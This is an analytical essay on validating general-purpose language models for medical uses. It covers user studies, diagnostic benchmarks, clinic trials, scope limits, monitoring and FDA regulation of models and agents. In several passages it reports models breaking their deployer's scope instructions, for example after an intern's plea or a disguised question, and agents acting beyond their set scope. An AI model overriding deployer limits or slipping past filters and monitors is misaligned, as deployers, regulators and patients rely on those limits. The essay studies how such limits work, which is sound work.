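Novices gain much more from models when the whole task is on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, and they often scored close to what the models scored alone. These novices could probably give the model a question as written, whereas the people in Bean's study had to decide which symptoms to mention.

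A developer that relies on written biology tests is therefore more likely to overestimate than underestimate how much a model would help a novice, which is the safer mistake. But Hong's result is about the models of summer 2025, and it gives little reassurance about much stronger models or about a trained biologist who already knows how to handle cells.

### From one kind of case to another

Diagnostic skill seems to carry over fairly well between kinds of cases. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study of MAI-DxO in *Science*. In this system, several AI agents question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) introduced the system and its benchmark, in which a separate language model holds the case file and reveals findings only when asked.

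MAI-DxO found the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians found it in 36% with textbooks and online references, and in 22% without them. On more typical emergency-department cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians scored 47%.

The emergency result is the better evidence for the view that testing doesn't need a stated use. A system that was good only at diagnosing the rare diseases often published in journals would probably do badly on ordinary emergencies, but MAI-DxO did almost equally well on both. IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) reports that much of MAI-DxO's skill comes from the underlying models. The best results came with GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI built for general use, not for either set of cases.

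The physicians were generalists working alone, but such complex cases usually go to specialists or teams, so 36% is a rather low standard for comparison. This limitation matters less for the typical emergencies, where the gap was still wide.

Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model working from the records of real emergency patients gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians. But hospital staff had written down each patient's history before the model saw it. The simulated patient in Microsoft's benchmark likewise never forgets a symptom or misunderstands a question. Both studies measure something close to *k* in the earlier formula.

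### Tools in working clinics

Penda Health runs primary-care clinics in Nairobi and a neighbouring county, where clinical officers with a three-year diploma see most patients. Its tool, AI Consult, reads the officer's notes during the visit and comments on them without the officer having to ask a question. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) reports that reviewers of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool.

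Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then ran a randomised trial of whether patients did better when clinicians used the tool, which used GPT-4o (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). They assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without it and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. A panel of experts decided whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days.

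Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. The confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The notes clearly improved, however. Reviewers of 2,000 visits found that officers with the tool had about 1.7 times the odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis and an appropriate treatment plan.

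Better notes may still have helped some patients. Agweyu and colleagues estimate an effect between 13 fewer and one more treatment failures per 1,000 patients, which makes a large benefit unlikely but a small one possible. Detecting modest differences in deaths or hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients, about as many as the Swedish breast-screening trial enrolled. The Swedish researchers had an obvious outcome to count, but Agweyu and colleagues regard it as an open question what a trial should measure when a general-purpose technology serves a field as broad as primary care.

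The officers often disregarded good advice. The experts examined 1,000 visits in which the tool had given its most serious type of warning, and judged about 92% of its advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so. The officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these visits and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered the officers' decisions about whether to follow it justified in only 28.4% of the visits.

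A study in Nigeria suggests another reason why better notes may not mean better care. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), health workers at two clinics in Kano drafted a care plan, read a language model's comments and revised the plan. A physician then examined and treated the same patient, and later compared the draft and revised plans without knowing which was which. For some patients, academic doctors made the same comparison from the written notes alone. The study covered 660 visits, but an early software error left only 491 for the physicians' blind comparison.

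The academic doctors preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. The model led health workers to drop some malaria tests that would have come back negative, but also to add unnecessary tests for anaemia and urinary infections. It didn't significantly increase the number of cases of these conditions they would have detected.

The health workers liked the help and changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. But the model's advice on tests and prescriptions was about as likely to move a plan away from the physician's as towards it, and the workers were only slightly better than chance at choosing the advice that moved it closer. When the researchers gave the model the symptoms the physician had noted, its advice improved, but this closed only a small part of the gap.

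Abaluck and colleagues can't prove that the physicians were right whenever they disagreed with the model. The laboratory tests are a useful check, but they cover only three conditions. Even so, the study is a warning to any hospital that plans to validate a tool by having experts read its documents, as the Dutch hospital did with its discharge summaries.

### Whether stronger models narrow the gap

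Most of the disappointing results come from models that are now old. Both Bean's participants and the Kenyan clinics used GPT-4o, which was released in 2024. That year, Lexin Zhou, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues reported in *Nature* that larger models had improved at hard questions but still failed some easy ones, so users couldn't find a level of difficulty below which it was safe to trust them. The study covered models up to GPT-4.

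Newer models are better at obvious cases, at least in tests. Fraile Navarro and colleagues wrote a scenario with unmistakable signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, and five recent models recognised the emergency in all 125 runs. The runs were all variations on a single patient's case, so they can't establish a low failure rate across emergencies. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports a test on breathing problems in which ChatGPT-5.5 gave advice that wasn't urgent enough in 4 of 50 answers about high-risk cases, and Grok 4.1 did so in 11.

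More medical knowledge mainly raises *k*, which was already close to its limit for Bean's scenarios. Stronger models could help more by improving the conversation, which would raise *s* and *t*. They might ask about missing symptoms, read the person's medical record, or end with one clear recommendation instead of a list of possibilities. To illustrate with invented values, if *k* rose to 0.98, *s* to 0.95 and *t* to 0.8, about 74% of people would name a relevant condition, more than twice the share in Bean's study.

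Part of *t* is outside the model's control. The Kenyan officers disregarded warnings that experts considered sound, and a patient may understand the advice but be unable to afford the hospital.

Test results for a model's knowledge and reasoning carry over to many uses, and developers can measure these abilities once for everyone. Results about what people tell a model, how they understand its answer and what they do next carry over much less reliably. Predictions from ability scales have the same limit, because they start from a question that someone has already written out properly. A trial with users might still inform similar deployments. For example, the way adults describe chest pain to one chatbot is probably a fair guide to how they would describe it to another, but not to how a cardiologist would.

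Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which real patients will talk to MAI-DxO. The researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent assessments, so they should learn how much worse a far stronger system performs when it has to get the facts from patients. The researchers would need to follow what the patients do afterwards to find out whether they understand its advice and act on it.

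## Whether a general-purpose model can be kept to one stated use

Evidence from validating a deployed model applies only while people use the model for what the hospital or company tested. If doctors start asking a discharge-letter tool for diagnoses, the tests on letters don't show how good the diagnoses will be. A general-purpose model can still answer such requests, so someone has to find a way to keep it from doing so.

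### Telling the model what not to do

The easiest limit to impose is a set of written instructions that the deployer gives the model before the user's first message. *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2025) tested whether such instructions could keep a model within the legal limits on software that isn't regulated as a medical device. In the US, some software that helps clinicians make decisions doesn't count as a medical device. It loses this exemption if it gives a specific directive about diagnosis or treatment, or if it advises on an emergency, when there is no time to check its reasoning.

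The researchers told GPT-4 and Llama 3 that they were a support tool in a doctor's office and had no FDA authorisation. They could inform a health professional but not direct or replace the professional's judgement, and giving a specific diagnosis or treatment would break the rules, especially in an emergency. Each model then received three requests: one about preventive care, one about an emergency (cardiac arrest, sepsis, anaphylaxis, stroke or opioid overdose), and finally a plea from a supposed intern who didn't know what to do.

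Each model answered each type of request 25 times, five times in each of five medical settings. The researchers then repeated the experiment with longer instructions that included 48 examples from the FDA's guidance. The table shows how often the final answers were device-like.

| Request | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with examples | Llama 3 | Llama 3 with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
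| Emergency | 100% | 100% | 52% | 52% |
| Intern's plea | 80% | 68% | 36% | 76% |

The examples made no overall difference in emergencies. After the intern's plea, Llama 3 broke the rules in 19 of 25 answers with the examples, compared with 9 without them. In four of the preventive-care conversations, Llama 3 began to give device-like advice and then replaced it with an apology, probably because a separate filter had removed the text.

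The experiment measured whether the models followed their instructions, not whether their advice was harmful. Much of the forbidden advice was what any bystander should do, such as giving naloxone for an opioid overdose, and someone could die if a model kept to the rules by not mentioning naloxone. Weissman and colleagues judged all the suggestions clinically appropriate, although this is hard to reconcile with their own list, in which Llama 3 suggests aspirin for an overdose. *From “assistant” to “autonomous”* reports that the FDA updated its guidance in 2026, so the legal limit may have changed. But the result is a problem for any maker who wants to define a product's use by writing it into the instructions.

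### Newer models

That experiment used 2024 versions of GPT-4 and Llama 3. Lei, Gumma and colleagues tested some newer models on a simpler kind of limit in *OffTopicEval* (2025). They wrote instructions for 21 single-purpose assistants, including a bank helper and a medical scheduler, and listed what each could and couldn't answer. They then asked questions the assistants were allowed to answer, exam questions from unrelated subjects, and the same exam questions reworded by a language model to look like part of the assistant's job.

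| Model | Accepted proper questions | Refused plain off-topic questions | Refused disguised questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |

The best models of 2025 followed such instructions far better than Llama 3.3 did, and today's models may do better still. But an algebra question put to a medical scheduler is easy to recognise as off-topic. In Weissman's experiment every question was about a patient, and the forbidden answers differed from the permitted ones mainly in how specific they were. A model could therefore be very good at refusing off-topic questions and still give the forbidden answers in Weissman's experiment.

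One simple fix is to follow each message with a line that refers the model back to its instructions. This raised Llama 3.3's refusal rate for disguised questions from 4% to 85%, and it still accepted 98% of the proper ones. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the same line cut acceptance of proper questions from 97% to 57%. A hospital would therefore have to retest this kind of fix whenever the model changed.

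Answering one off-topic question can also make a model more likely to answer others. Llama 3.3, acting as a human-resources assistant, refused 99.6% of plain off-topic questions, but only 53% after it had answered a disguised one. *ScopeBench* (2026) found that agents, which choose their own steps, stayed within their set scope in 34% to 87% of runs, depending on the model.

### Training and filters

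A developer can also train a model to refuse everything outside its job. *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (Yunis, Huo and colleagues, 2024) tested this on small models, typically with 2,048 requests to accept and 2,048 to refuse. Instructions alone weren't enough to keep the models to their job. Ordinary fine-tuning, which teaches the model to reply "I cannot answer that", worked best when the example requests to refuse were varied.

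When the training examples weren't varied, a method called circuit breakers did better. It changes the model's internal representation of an unwanted request so that the model can't produce a normal answer. In one comparison, a model with instructions alone refused 42% of irrelevant requests of kinds missing from the training examples. With circuit breakers it refused 79%, so about one in five still got through.

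Filters are separate programs that check the question, the answer or both. They are easy to update, but Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, point out that they depend on fixed categories and a finite set of labelled examples. Adding a second filter helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose a filter on questions and a filter on answers each miss 20% of out-of-scope requests. If their mistakes are unrelated, 4% get past both. If both miss the same requests, such as those with odd phrasing, 20% do.

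### A provable limit on topic

All of these methods make off-topic answers less likely, but none comes with a proof. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) prove a limited claim in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*. In their system, a capable model writes answers, and a small guide model is trained only on text about the permitted topic. The system returns an answer only if the capable model wasn't too much more likely to write it than the guide model was.

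Let *L* be the chance that the capable model writes a particular answer *y* to the user's question, and *G* the chance that the guide model would write *y* without seeing any question. Let *N* be the length of *y* in tokens (words or parts of words), and *k* a number that sets how strict the system is. The system accepts *y* only if

*L* ≤ 2^(*kN*) × *G*

So on each try, the chance that the user receives *y* is at most 2^(*kN*) × *G*. If the system makes up to *T* tries, the overall chance is at most *T* times that limit. The guide model does not receive the question as input, so no wording of the question can raise either limit.

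The limit also makes the system reject some good answers. A medical version built on Llama 3 8B scored 73.4% on a set of medical research questions without the limit. The score fell to 66.7% when the system capped the chance of every off-topic answer in the test set at one in 100,000, and to 47.7% when the cap was one in ten billion.

The cap also applies to each exact answer separately. If some forbidden advice can be worded in a million ways and the probability of each is capped at one in ten billion, the probability of giving the advice in any wording is capped only at one in ten thousand.

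More importantly for medicine, an answer can be on topic but wrong. In an example from Emde and colleagues, a tax chatbot may properly answer "Once a year" when asked how often a tax report is due. The guide model would accept the same answer to a question about how often to shower. A wrong drug dose would likewise be on topic for a medical chatbot.

### Forms, menus and access

A fixed form is a much stronger limit because the user can't ask for anything else. The doctor presses a button, and ordinary software writes the request to the model. A fixed list of allowed answers limits the output in the same way. If a triage tool can return only "routine", "urgent" or "emergency", it can't recommend a drug, though it can still label a heart attack "routine".

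Such design choices can also change a product's legal status. *Reaching the last mile?* (2026) considers chatbots that collect patients' own reports of their health. Under EU law, a chatbot that only supplies combined data to a research registry isn't a medical device. If it adds up scores for a clinician who can check the original answers, it probably belongs in the lowest risk class. If it suggests diagnoses or treatments for a life-threatening condition without clinical oversight, it may belong in the highest.

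Access limits control who can use a deployment and which records and other programs the model can reach. Ordinary software can enforce these limits reliably, so a model with no connection to the prescribing system can't issue a prescription. But a doctor with permission to use the tool can still ask it a question outside its stated use.

### Independent checks before an output takes effect

Engineers who build robots and self-driving vehicles often assume that the most complex part of the system will sometimes be wrong, so they add a simpler safeguard. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) want to use this approach for physical systems that contain general-purpose models. The model would act as an assistant, and other software would check its outputs wherever engineers can specify what is correct.

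In one design, a capable but unpredictable controller normally runs the machine while a monitor watches it. If the machine is about to break a safety limit, the monitor hands control to a simpler controller that engineers have verified. For example, a delivery drone's model might plan a route while the monitor checks wind speed and distance to buildings. If the wind rises above the tested range, the simple controller lands the drone.

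This comes close to enforcing an operational design domain, because the model's plans take effect only under tested conditions. But the monitor needs accurate information about current conditions. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that sensor noise and perception errors carry over into the description of the world that the checks use, so a drone that fails to detect a power line may fly into it after passing every check. Their paper is also a research agenda, not a report of a working system.

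Ramnauth and colleagues have built a similar system for conversation, the Grounded Observer. One model generates a reply, and an observer checks it against a set of rules and can block it, request another or change the subject. The observer tracks the whole conversation because a series of replies that each look fine can gradually move a chatbot into a role it shouldn't have. The researchers have used it for small talk, autism therapy at home and calming pupils in schools.

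They don't claim a formal guarantee, since no instrument measures whether a reply is escalating a conflict the way one measures wind speed. They describe a trade-off in which a safeguard can cover many situations weakly or a few strongly. A strong, narrow safeguard suits a drone because the drone's limits are measurable and it has a safe alternative to flying. It also suits some medical outputs, such as a proposed dose, which software can compare with a permitted range and, if it is too high, leave the field blank for the doctor. Software can't do the same for an explanation of why a patient became confused.

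### A free-text question to the discharge tool

Suppose the imaginary hospital adds a text box to its discharge tool because doctors want to request changes, such as a shorter draft. A doctor then types, "Could her new tablets explain the confusion?" Nobody has recorded that explanation, so an answer would go beyond the tool's stated use.

| Limit | What happens to the question |
|---|---|
| Instructions not to suggest new diagnoses | The model may refuse, but nobody can count on it |
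| Filter on topics | The question passes, because it is about this patient's hospital stay |
| Access limits | The question passes, because the doctor may see this record |
| Fixed form | The new box has removed this limit |
| A link from each sentence to a note | The answer could link to the drug chart and to a note about confusion, though neither connects the two |
| No direct writing to the record | The answer stays out of the letter unless the doctor copies it in |

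The doctor's signature is also a weaker safeguard than before. Doctors were supposed to check each draft against the record, but the record contains nothing they can check this answer against. The answer can also affect the patient without appearing in the letter, because the doctor might read it and stop the tablets. Once the doctor has read the answer, no safeguard comparable to a monitor that cuts a drone's motors can stop them from acting on it.

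The hospital could replace the box with buttons for "shorter" and "plainer language", which would serve the original purpose and restore the strong limit. A doctor could still get around the limit by typing a question into the patient's notes and pressing the button for a new draft, but that would take some determination, and a hospital can test for it.

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends testing a model with out-of-scope requests and counts any answer as a failure, even a technically correct one. If the model answered none of 3,000 such requests, the rule of three would give 95% confidence that it answers fewer than 0.1% of similar requests. That estimate would not apply to a person who keeps rewording a question until the model answers it.

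Output beyond the stated use could also change what kind of product the hospital is running. *How to bring generative AI to oncology practice* distinguishes narrative text that a human signs, which is documentation, from orders that a computer could carry out, which make the software look like a medical device.

### Two products with stated limits

At least one product built on a language model has been certified as a medical device in Europe. VDE (2025), a technology organisation that worked with the company on the approval, reports that the German tool Prof. Valmed was the first AI-supported clinical decision support tool to receive an EU certificate in class IIb, the second-highest of the four main risk classes. The tool helps medical professionals with diagnosis and other decisions by searching a database of validated medical sources and giving references with its answers, according to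 heise online's *Clinical co-pilot receives first approval for Class IIb medical device*.

This is a broad intended use. T-Systems, a commercial partner, adds that the tool considers the patient's history and records. The intended use restricts who asks and where the information comes from much more than which medical questions they ask. The certificate therefore counts against the view that regulators can approve only very narrow uses of a language model. But a buyer can't learn from it how often the tool is wrong about, say, children's kidneys, and a list of trusted sources doesn't guarantee a correct answer. *From “assistant” to “autonomous”* warns that a model can cite a real source for a claim that the source doesn't support.

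Limbic's Unpacked, the telephone therapy service in the FDA's pilot, has much tighter limits. According to City AM, it is for people with clinically significant depression or anxiety who are on Medicare, the US insurance programme mainly for over-65s. Licensed clinicians supervise every patient. Innolitics' *Early Lessons on What It Takes* (2026) lists exclusions including suicidal thoughts, psychosis, dementia, eating disorders, and frailty in people over 80.

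Software around the general-purpose model checks each message from the patient, sends people at risk to a human, and writes narrow instructions for the model's reply. It then checks the reply before the patient hears it. Limbic has published F1 scores for many of these checks. F1 combines the share of real cases a check finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. The check for off-topic messages and attempts to get round the rules scored 0.84, and the check for risk of suicide or abuse scored 0.69. If the two shares were equal, the risk check would have missed 31% of risky messages, but the true figure could be higher or lower. The supervising clinicians may notice some of what it misses.

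Limbic also ran a randomised study in which 227 volunteers with problems such as low mood or worry had one session with a human therapist, a language model alone, or the same model inside Limbic's software. Clinicians rated the transcripts without knowing which kind of session each came from. On a standard scale of therapists' skill, the models inside Limbic's software averaged 4.5, compared with 3.2 for the models alone, and they also scored higher than the human therapists. The study used four different models, and their results were more alike inside the software than outside it. A maker may therefore be able to keep a product's performance fairly steady when the underlying model changes.

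But the study measured how good the therapy looked in a single session, not whether people got better, and volunteers who weren't at risk of harming themselves may differ a lot from older patients with depression. The FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) states that the agency has not yet evaluated whether the devices in the pilot, called TEMPO, are effective for their intended uses. Innolitics therefore seems too generous in taking Limbic's place in the pilot to mean that the FDA considers the clinical evidence sufficient for sale.

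### What people lose when the limit is tight

Limits also rule out uses that people want. *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* reports interviews with trainee GPs in Germany, several of whom used language models to think of diagnoses they might have missed. One described being inspired but not persuaded by the model. The discharge tool does not allow this use. Innolitics also notes that a tightly controlled product may not benefit when the model inside it improves.

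The MHRA regulates medical devices in the UK. Its *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop*, which isn't official policy, reports that participants at the regulator's workshop wanted makers to build in technical limits because disclaimers alone were too weak. But participants also saw that people who can't get an answer from a strongly limited tool may ask a general assistant without such limits, so they recommended that unregulated language models stop giving medical advice.

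That remedy would take advice away from people who have no good alternative, including the father whose daughter has a fever. It would also be hard to enforce. The makers of general assistants can't replace the chat box with a form, so they would have to rely on instructions, training and filters. Weissman's experiment shows how badly instructions can fail to stop a model from giving medical advice.

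Whether a limit makes patients safer depends on where the refused questions go. Suppose that the discharge tool, with its question box, would give harmful answers to 5% of doctors' out-of-scope questions. A consumer chatbot that can't see the record would do so 8% of the time, and a colleague 3% of the time. If a share *x* of the refused questions goes to the chatbot and the rest go to colleagues, the harmful share becomes

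8*x* + 3(1 − *x*) = 3 + 5*x* per cent

The limit reduces harm only if *x* is below 40%. These numbers are invented, but a hospital could estimate the real ones by logging refused questions and asking doctors what they did next. It could also lower *x* by making a senior colleague easier to reach at night.

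## Whether use-by-use validation can keep up with new uses, models and agents

Suppose a company can keep its product to 200 stated uses. By the rule of three, it takes 3,000 tests without a failure to support a claim that one use fails in fewer than one case in 1,000, so the company needs 600,000 tests for all 200 uses. If a clinician takes ten minutes to check each answer, that is 100,000 hours, or more than 50 years of full-time work for one person, and a new version of the model may invalidate the results.

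The testing burden grows as new versions arrive faster. If a developer released four models in seven weeks, a company that adopted each one and repeated every test would need to run 2.4 million tests in that time, or about 49,000 a day.

With so many claims, some bad uses will also pass by luck. If all 200 uses failed an average of once in 1,000 cases, each would have about a 5% chance of passing, so about ten would pass.

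If doctors find two new uses a month and each takes six months to validate, about twelve uses will be waiting for results at any time, even if the testers never fall behind.

No company has to work quite like this. A company can stay on one version of a model for as long as the developer offers it, and Innolitics advises device makers to negotiate this with their suppliers. The 200 uses may also be spread across many companies, and most uses don't need such a strict claim. If 20 of them are dangerous enough to need 3,000 tests each, and the other 180 need only 100 each, enough to support a claim that the failure rate is under 3%, the total falls to 78,000. Paragon Health Institute (2025), a US think tank, similarly would concentrate checks after release on AI devices that are both unpredictable and able to do patients serious harm.

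### Making repeated tests cheaper

Running a model 600,000 times is probably cheap compared with paying clinicians to judge the answers, so automating the judging would save the most money. Innolitics suggests that people mark 1,000 reports instead of 10,000, and that the maker train a language model on those 1,000 to judge the rest.

An automatic judge will miss some errors, but the rule of three can allow for that. Let *p* be the product's rate of serious errors, *s* the share of them that the judge notices, and *n* the number of tests. The judge flags a share *ps* of the answers. If it flags none, *ps* is below about 3/*n*, so

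*p* < 3/(*ns*)

With 3,000 tests, the limit rises from 0.1% to 0.11% if the judge detects 90% of serious errors, and to 0.2% if it detects only half. In the second case, the company can get the limit back to 0.1% by running 6,000 tests.

It is harder to measure *s*. If one report in 1,000 has a serious error, the 1,000 reports that people marked will contain about one, which is too few to measure what share the judge misses. Overall agreement with the experts doesn't help much, because a judge that approved everything would agree with them 99.9% of the time. Innolitics proposed that engineers and radiologists audit the judge against acceptance rates above 95%. For errors this rare, testers would also have to plant some, as the imaginary hospital did to test its doctors.

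Companies could also share tests. According to the law firm WSGR, the FDA asks in its 2026 discussion paper whether qualified third parties could keep sets of test cases secret and run parts of the assessment. Secrecy matters more when companies retest often. A maker that sees the same 3,000 cases after every update can adjust its instructions until those cases pass, without improving the product on other cases. Paragon Health Institute recommends periodically retesting some AI devices on the test data from their original review. That would cost little, but a maker that holds the data could adjust its product to them in the same way.

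Another way to save time is for regulators to approve a maker's plan for certain changes in advance, so that the maker doesn't have to apply again for each one. According to Covington, the first such plans for AI devices appeared in 2020, several years before Congress authorised them. A plan reduces waiting and paperwork, but the maker still has to run the tests. It also works only for changes the maker can describe beforehand, such as adding three drugs to a list. Hall Render sees this as a problem for updates to the underlying model, since the maker can't specify how a model that doesn't exist yet will differ from the current one.

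### What the developer knows and what the hospital knows

A device maker may not control when its model changes. According to Arnold & Porter, the FDA's paper lists three sources of change: the device maker's own updates, a model that keeps evolving, and updates by an outside developer. As of November 2024, the FDA had not approved any device that keeps learning in use, according to Helsedirektoratet, the Norwegian health directorate. Updates by outside developers are therefore probably a more pressing problem than models that keep evolving.

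Designing good tests requires knowledge that is split between the outside developer and the hospital. The developer knows how it trained the model and what it changed in the latest version, while the hospital knows what its doctors ask, how they write their notes and which mistakes would hurt its patients.

Contracts can require developers to announce updates, and device makers can watch for unannounced ones. Innolitics has proposed rerunning a fixed test every night. This could quickly reveal that a model had changed, because many answers would differ from the night before. Showing that the change was dangerous would take much longer. If the model used to fail two of 200 cases and now fails four, the difference may be due to which cases are in the test, and rerunning the same 200 cases for a month won't show whether the model fails more often in general.

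The FDA's paper suggests developers could voluntarily give the agency confidential files, called foundation model device master files, about their models. According to Hall Render, a file might describe the model's design, where its training data came from, its known weaknesses, its results on medical tests and for different groups of patients, and the developer's commitments about updates. Device makers could refer to the file in their own applications if the developer agreed. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, explained the idea to MedTech Dive by comparing the developer to a gel capsule maker. The capsule maker may not want to share its recipe, but the FDA needs it to assess a drug that comes in the capsule.

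Such files would save many device makers from asking a developer for the same information. But the information would go to the FDA, not necessarily to the device makers and hospitals that have to design the tests. If a file showed that a model often got children's doses wrong, a device maker might find out only when a reviewer asked for more evidence. A file about one version also provides little information about the next, so the commitments about updates may be the most useful part.

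Developers might not submit files. Innolitics quotes the FDA's paper as referring to their "limited incentive to disclose", and medical devices are probably a small part of the business of a company that sells its model to every industry. Innolitics thinks disclosure could still help a developer stand out to device makers choosing a model.

### Less evidence before release, more afterwards

The FDA also asks whether it should sometimes "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a device if the maker monitors it more closely after release. WSGR describes three forms of monitoring in the paper. The maker could rerun its tests on a schedule and after events such as a change of model. It could also look for drift, a gradual loss of performance as patients, data or parts of the model change. Independent clinicians could review samples of real inputs and outputs.

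Innolitics considers this the most important idea in the paper. Innolitics argues that a study before release measures one version of a model on one group of patients, months before launch, and that paying for it can bankrupt a company. Monitoring covers the patients and the version in actual use, and can catch failures nobody predicted. Innolitics works for device makers, who would save money on studies, but its point about versions is a good one, because a study that takes a year may well describe a model the developer has since replaced several times.

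The FDA has some experience with such arrangements. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports that one FDA regulation for a new type of device required manufacturers to have a plan for managing performance after release. But Lenz writes that the agency's device centre has been reluctant to make a similar trade in practice, although it suggested one in earlier guidance. She adds that US quality rules require new verification after release when a device's design changes, whereas these devices may drift without any distinct change.

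### How many people a fault reaches first

Suppose reviewers check a random fraction *f* of all outputs and notice a share *c* of the serious errors in them. Each serious error then has a chance *fc* of coming to light. The average number of serious errors up to and including the first one the reviewers find is

1/(*fc*)

If a hospital sends 700 discharge letters a week and doctors recheck 50 of them, *f* is 1/14. Even if these doctors notice every serious error they see, an average of 14 letters with serious errors will have gone out by the time they find one. This average is the same whatever the error rate, but finding the first error takes about four weeks at a rate of 0.5% and about 20 weeks at 0.1%.

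The result is much worse for a consumer chatbot. If 40 million people a day each ask one health question and reviewers check 1,000 of those answers at random, about 40,000 people will, on average, receive a particular dangerous error before reviewers find it, though complaints might expose it sooner.

The FDA asks whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could help with monitoring. Such an agent could check every output, so *f* would equal 1. If it detected 70% of serious errors, it would take an average of 1.4 serious errors to detect one. But it might never detect some types of error, so somebody has to validate the agent too, and the FDA asks how.

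One bad letter doesn't prove that the tool has got worse, because doctors make serious errors too, so the hospital may need to see several before it acts. Reviewers will also miss some harm. A letter can match the record perfectly and still lead to bad care, and the patient may turn up months later at a different hospital.

Patients bear the harm in the meantime, while the company has saved the cost of a larger study. They may not know that the hospital uses the tool. But people also suffer while they wait for a useful device. WSGR reports that the FDA asks whether it should sometimes compare a device with the care people would get without it, which could be a long wait for a specialist or no care at all. Accepting more uncertainty seems easier to justify in those cases than for a tool that mainly saves doctors time.

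A regulator could also make the early period safer by starting with *f* equal to 1, so that at the first two hospitals independent doctors would check every letter before anyone sent it. The maker could expand to other hospitals as the results came in. This is close to the supervised practice in the licensing proposals, and it would cost less as the reviewers moved to smaller samples.

### Who should do the work

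The FDA received more than 500 comments on its paper, and their advice varied widely, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the comments came from patients, healthcare providers and device companies.

Vaidya reported that some provider groups want developers to be responsible for safety and performance. These groups have a good argument about cost. A small clinic can't run 3,000 tests after every update, while a developer can run them once for all its customers and notice a fault that appears at several hospitals. But a developer can't easily learn how carefully one hospital's doctors check their drafts, so the hospital has to do part of the work.

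The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device makers, model developers and health systems, was more concerned with how much evidence the FDA would require. It wants requirements to rise smoothly with risk, because sharp lines between categories would encourage makers to design around the lines instead of the risk. It also opposes treating a function as riskier just because patients use it, and wants industry and standards bodies to help develop evaluation standards. Its preference for testing specific tasks over general competency leads to the 600,000 tests in the example. In practice, the amount of testing would depend on how many tasks a maker claims and how much evidence the FDA considers proportionate to each.

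Similar disagreements go back to the FDA's 2024 advisory meeting on generative AI. RAPS reports that panel members debated whether manufacturers or the health systems that deploy the products should be accountable. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that, after the meeting, the device makers' lobby AdvaMed argued that the FDA's existing powers were sufficient before and after release, while the American College of Radiology said the agency needed to update its approval routes.

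Monitoring of the AI that hospitals have is already patchy. The American Hospital Association told the FDA in December 2025 that gaps remained in monitoring after deployment, according to the trade magazine 24x7. Kellie Owens, the NYU ethicist, told MedTech Dive that vendors should make sure their products keep working well, but that in her experience "that's not always happening". Kayla Cristales of Haynes Boone expects the FDA to rely heavily on companies to report how their devices are changing. If so, less evidence before release would make the FDA more dependent on those reports.

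### What an intended use could specify for an agent

When the system is an agent, the stated task is a poorer guide to what it will do. If the hospital tells an agent to arrange follow-up for discharged patients, the agent might book a scan, message the patient, contact the GP, or change a prescription that seems to conflict with the letter. All of these arguably serve the task, but a mistake with the prescription could kill the patient.

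Testers can still learn a lot by running the agent on a sample of cases. An agent with ten possible actions at each of eight steps has 100 million possible sequences, but as with mammograms, testers don't need to try them all. A bigger problem is that the agent's choices depend on what it finds along the way. A new tool or a redesigned booking page can lead it to do things it never did in the tests. Mistakes also add up over long tasks. If each of 20 steps has a 1% chance of a mistake that the agent doesn't correct, about 18% of tasks will contain at least one.

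The FDA has not proposed separate rules for agents, according to Covington. Hall Render reports that the agency asks how an agent's independence, tools and chains of actions should affect the acceptance criteria. Some agents, including ones that coordinate care or contact patients, may not be medical devices. The follow-up agent might therefore be outside the FDA's rules until it did something clinically significant, such as changing the prescription.

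An intended use for an agent could specify limits on its actions as well as its task. For the follow-up agent, the hospital might write:

| What the statement specifies | Example | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | The agent can read the letter and the calendar, book visits and send messages from a fixed list, but can't change prescriptions | Check the access settings and try to get round them |
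| Limits on consequences | It can make at most three bookings per patient, and staff can cancel any of them within 24 hours | Check that the software blocks a fourth booking and that cancelling works |
| Conditions for handing back to a person | A patient reports a new symptom, no visit is free in time, or a tool fails twice | Run cases that meet each condition and count how often the agent carries on alone |

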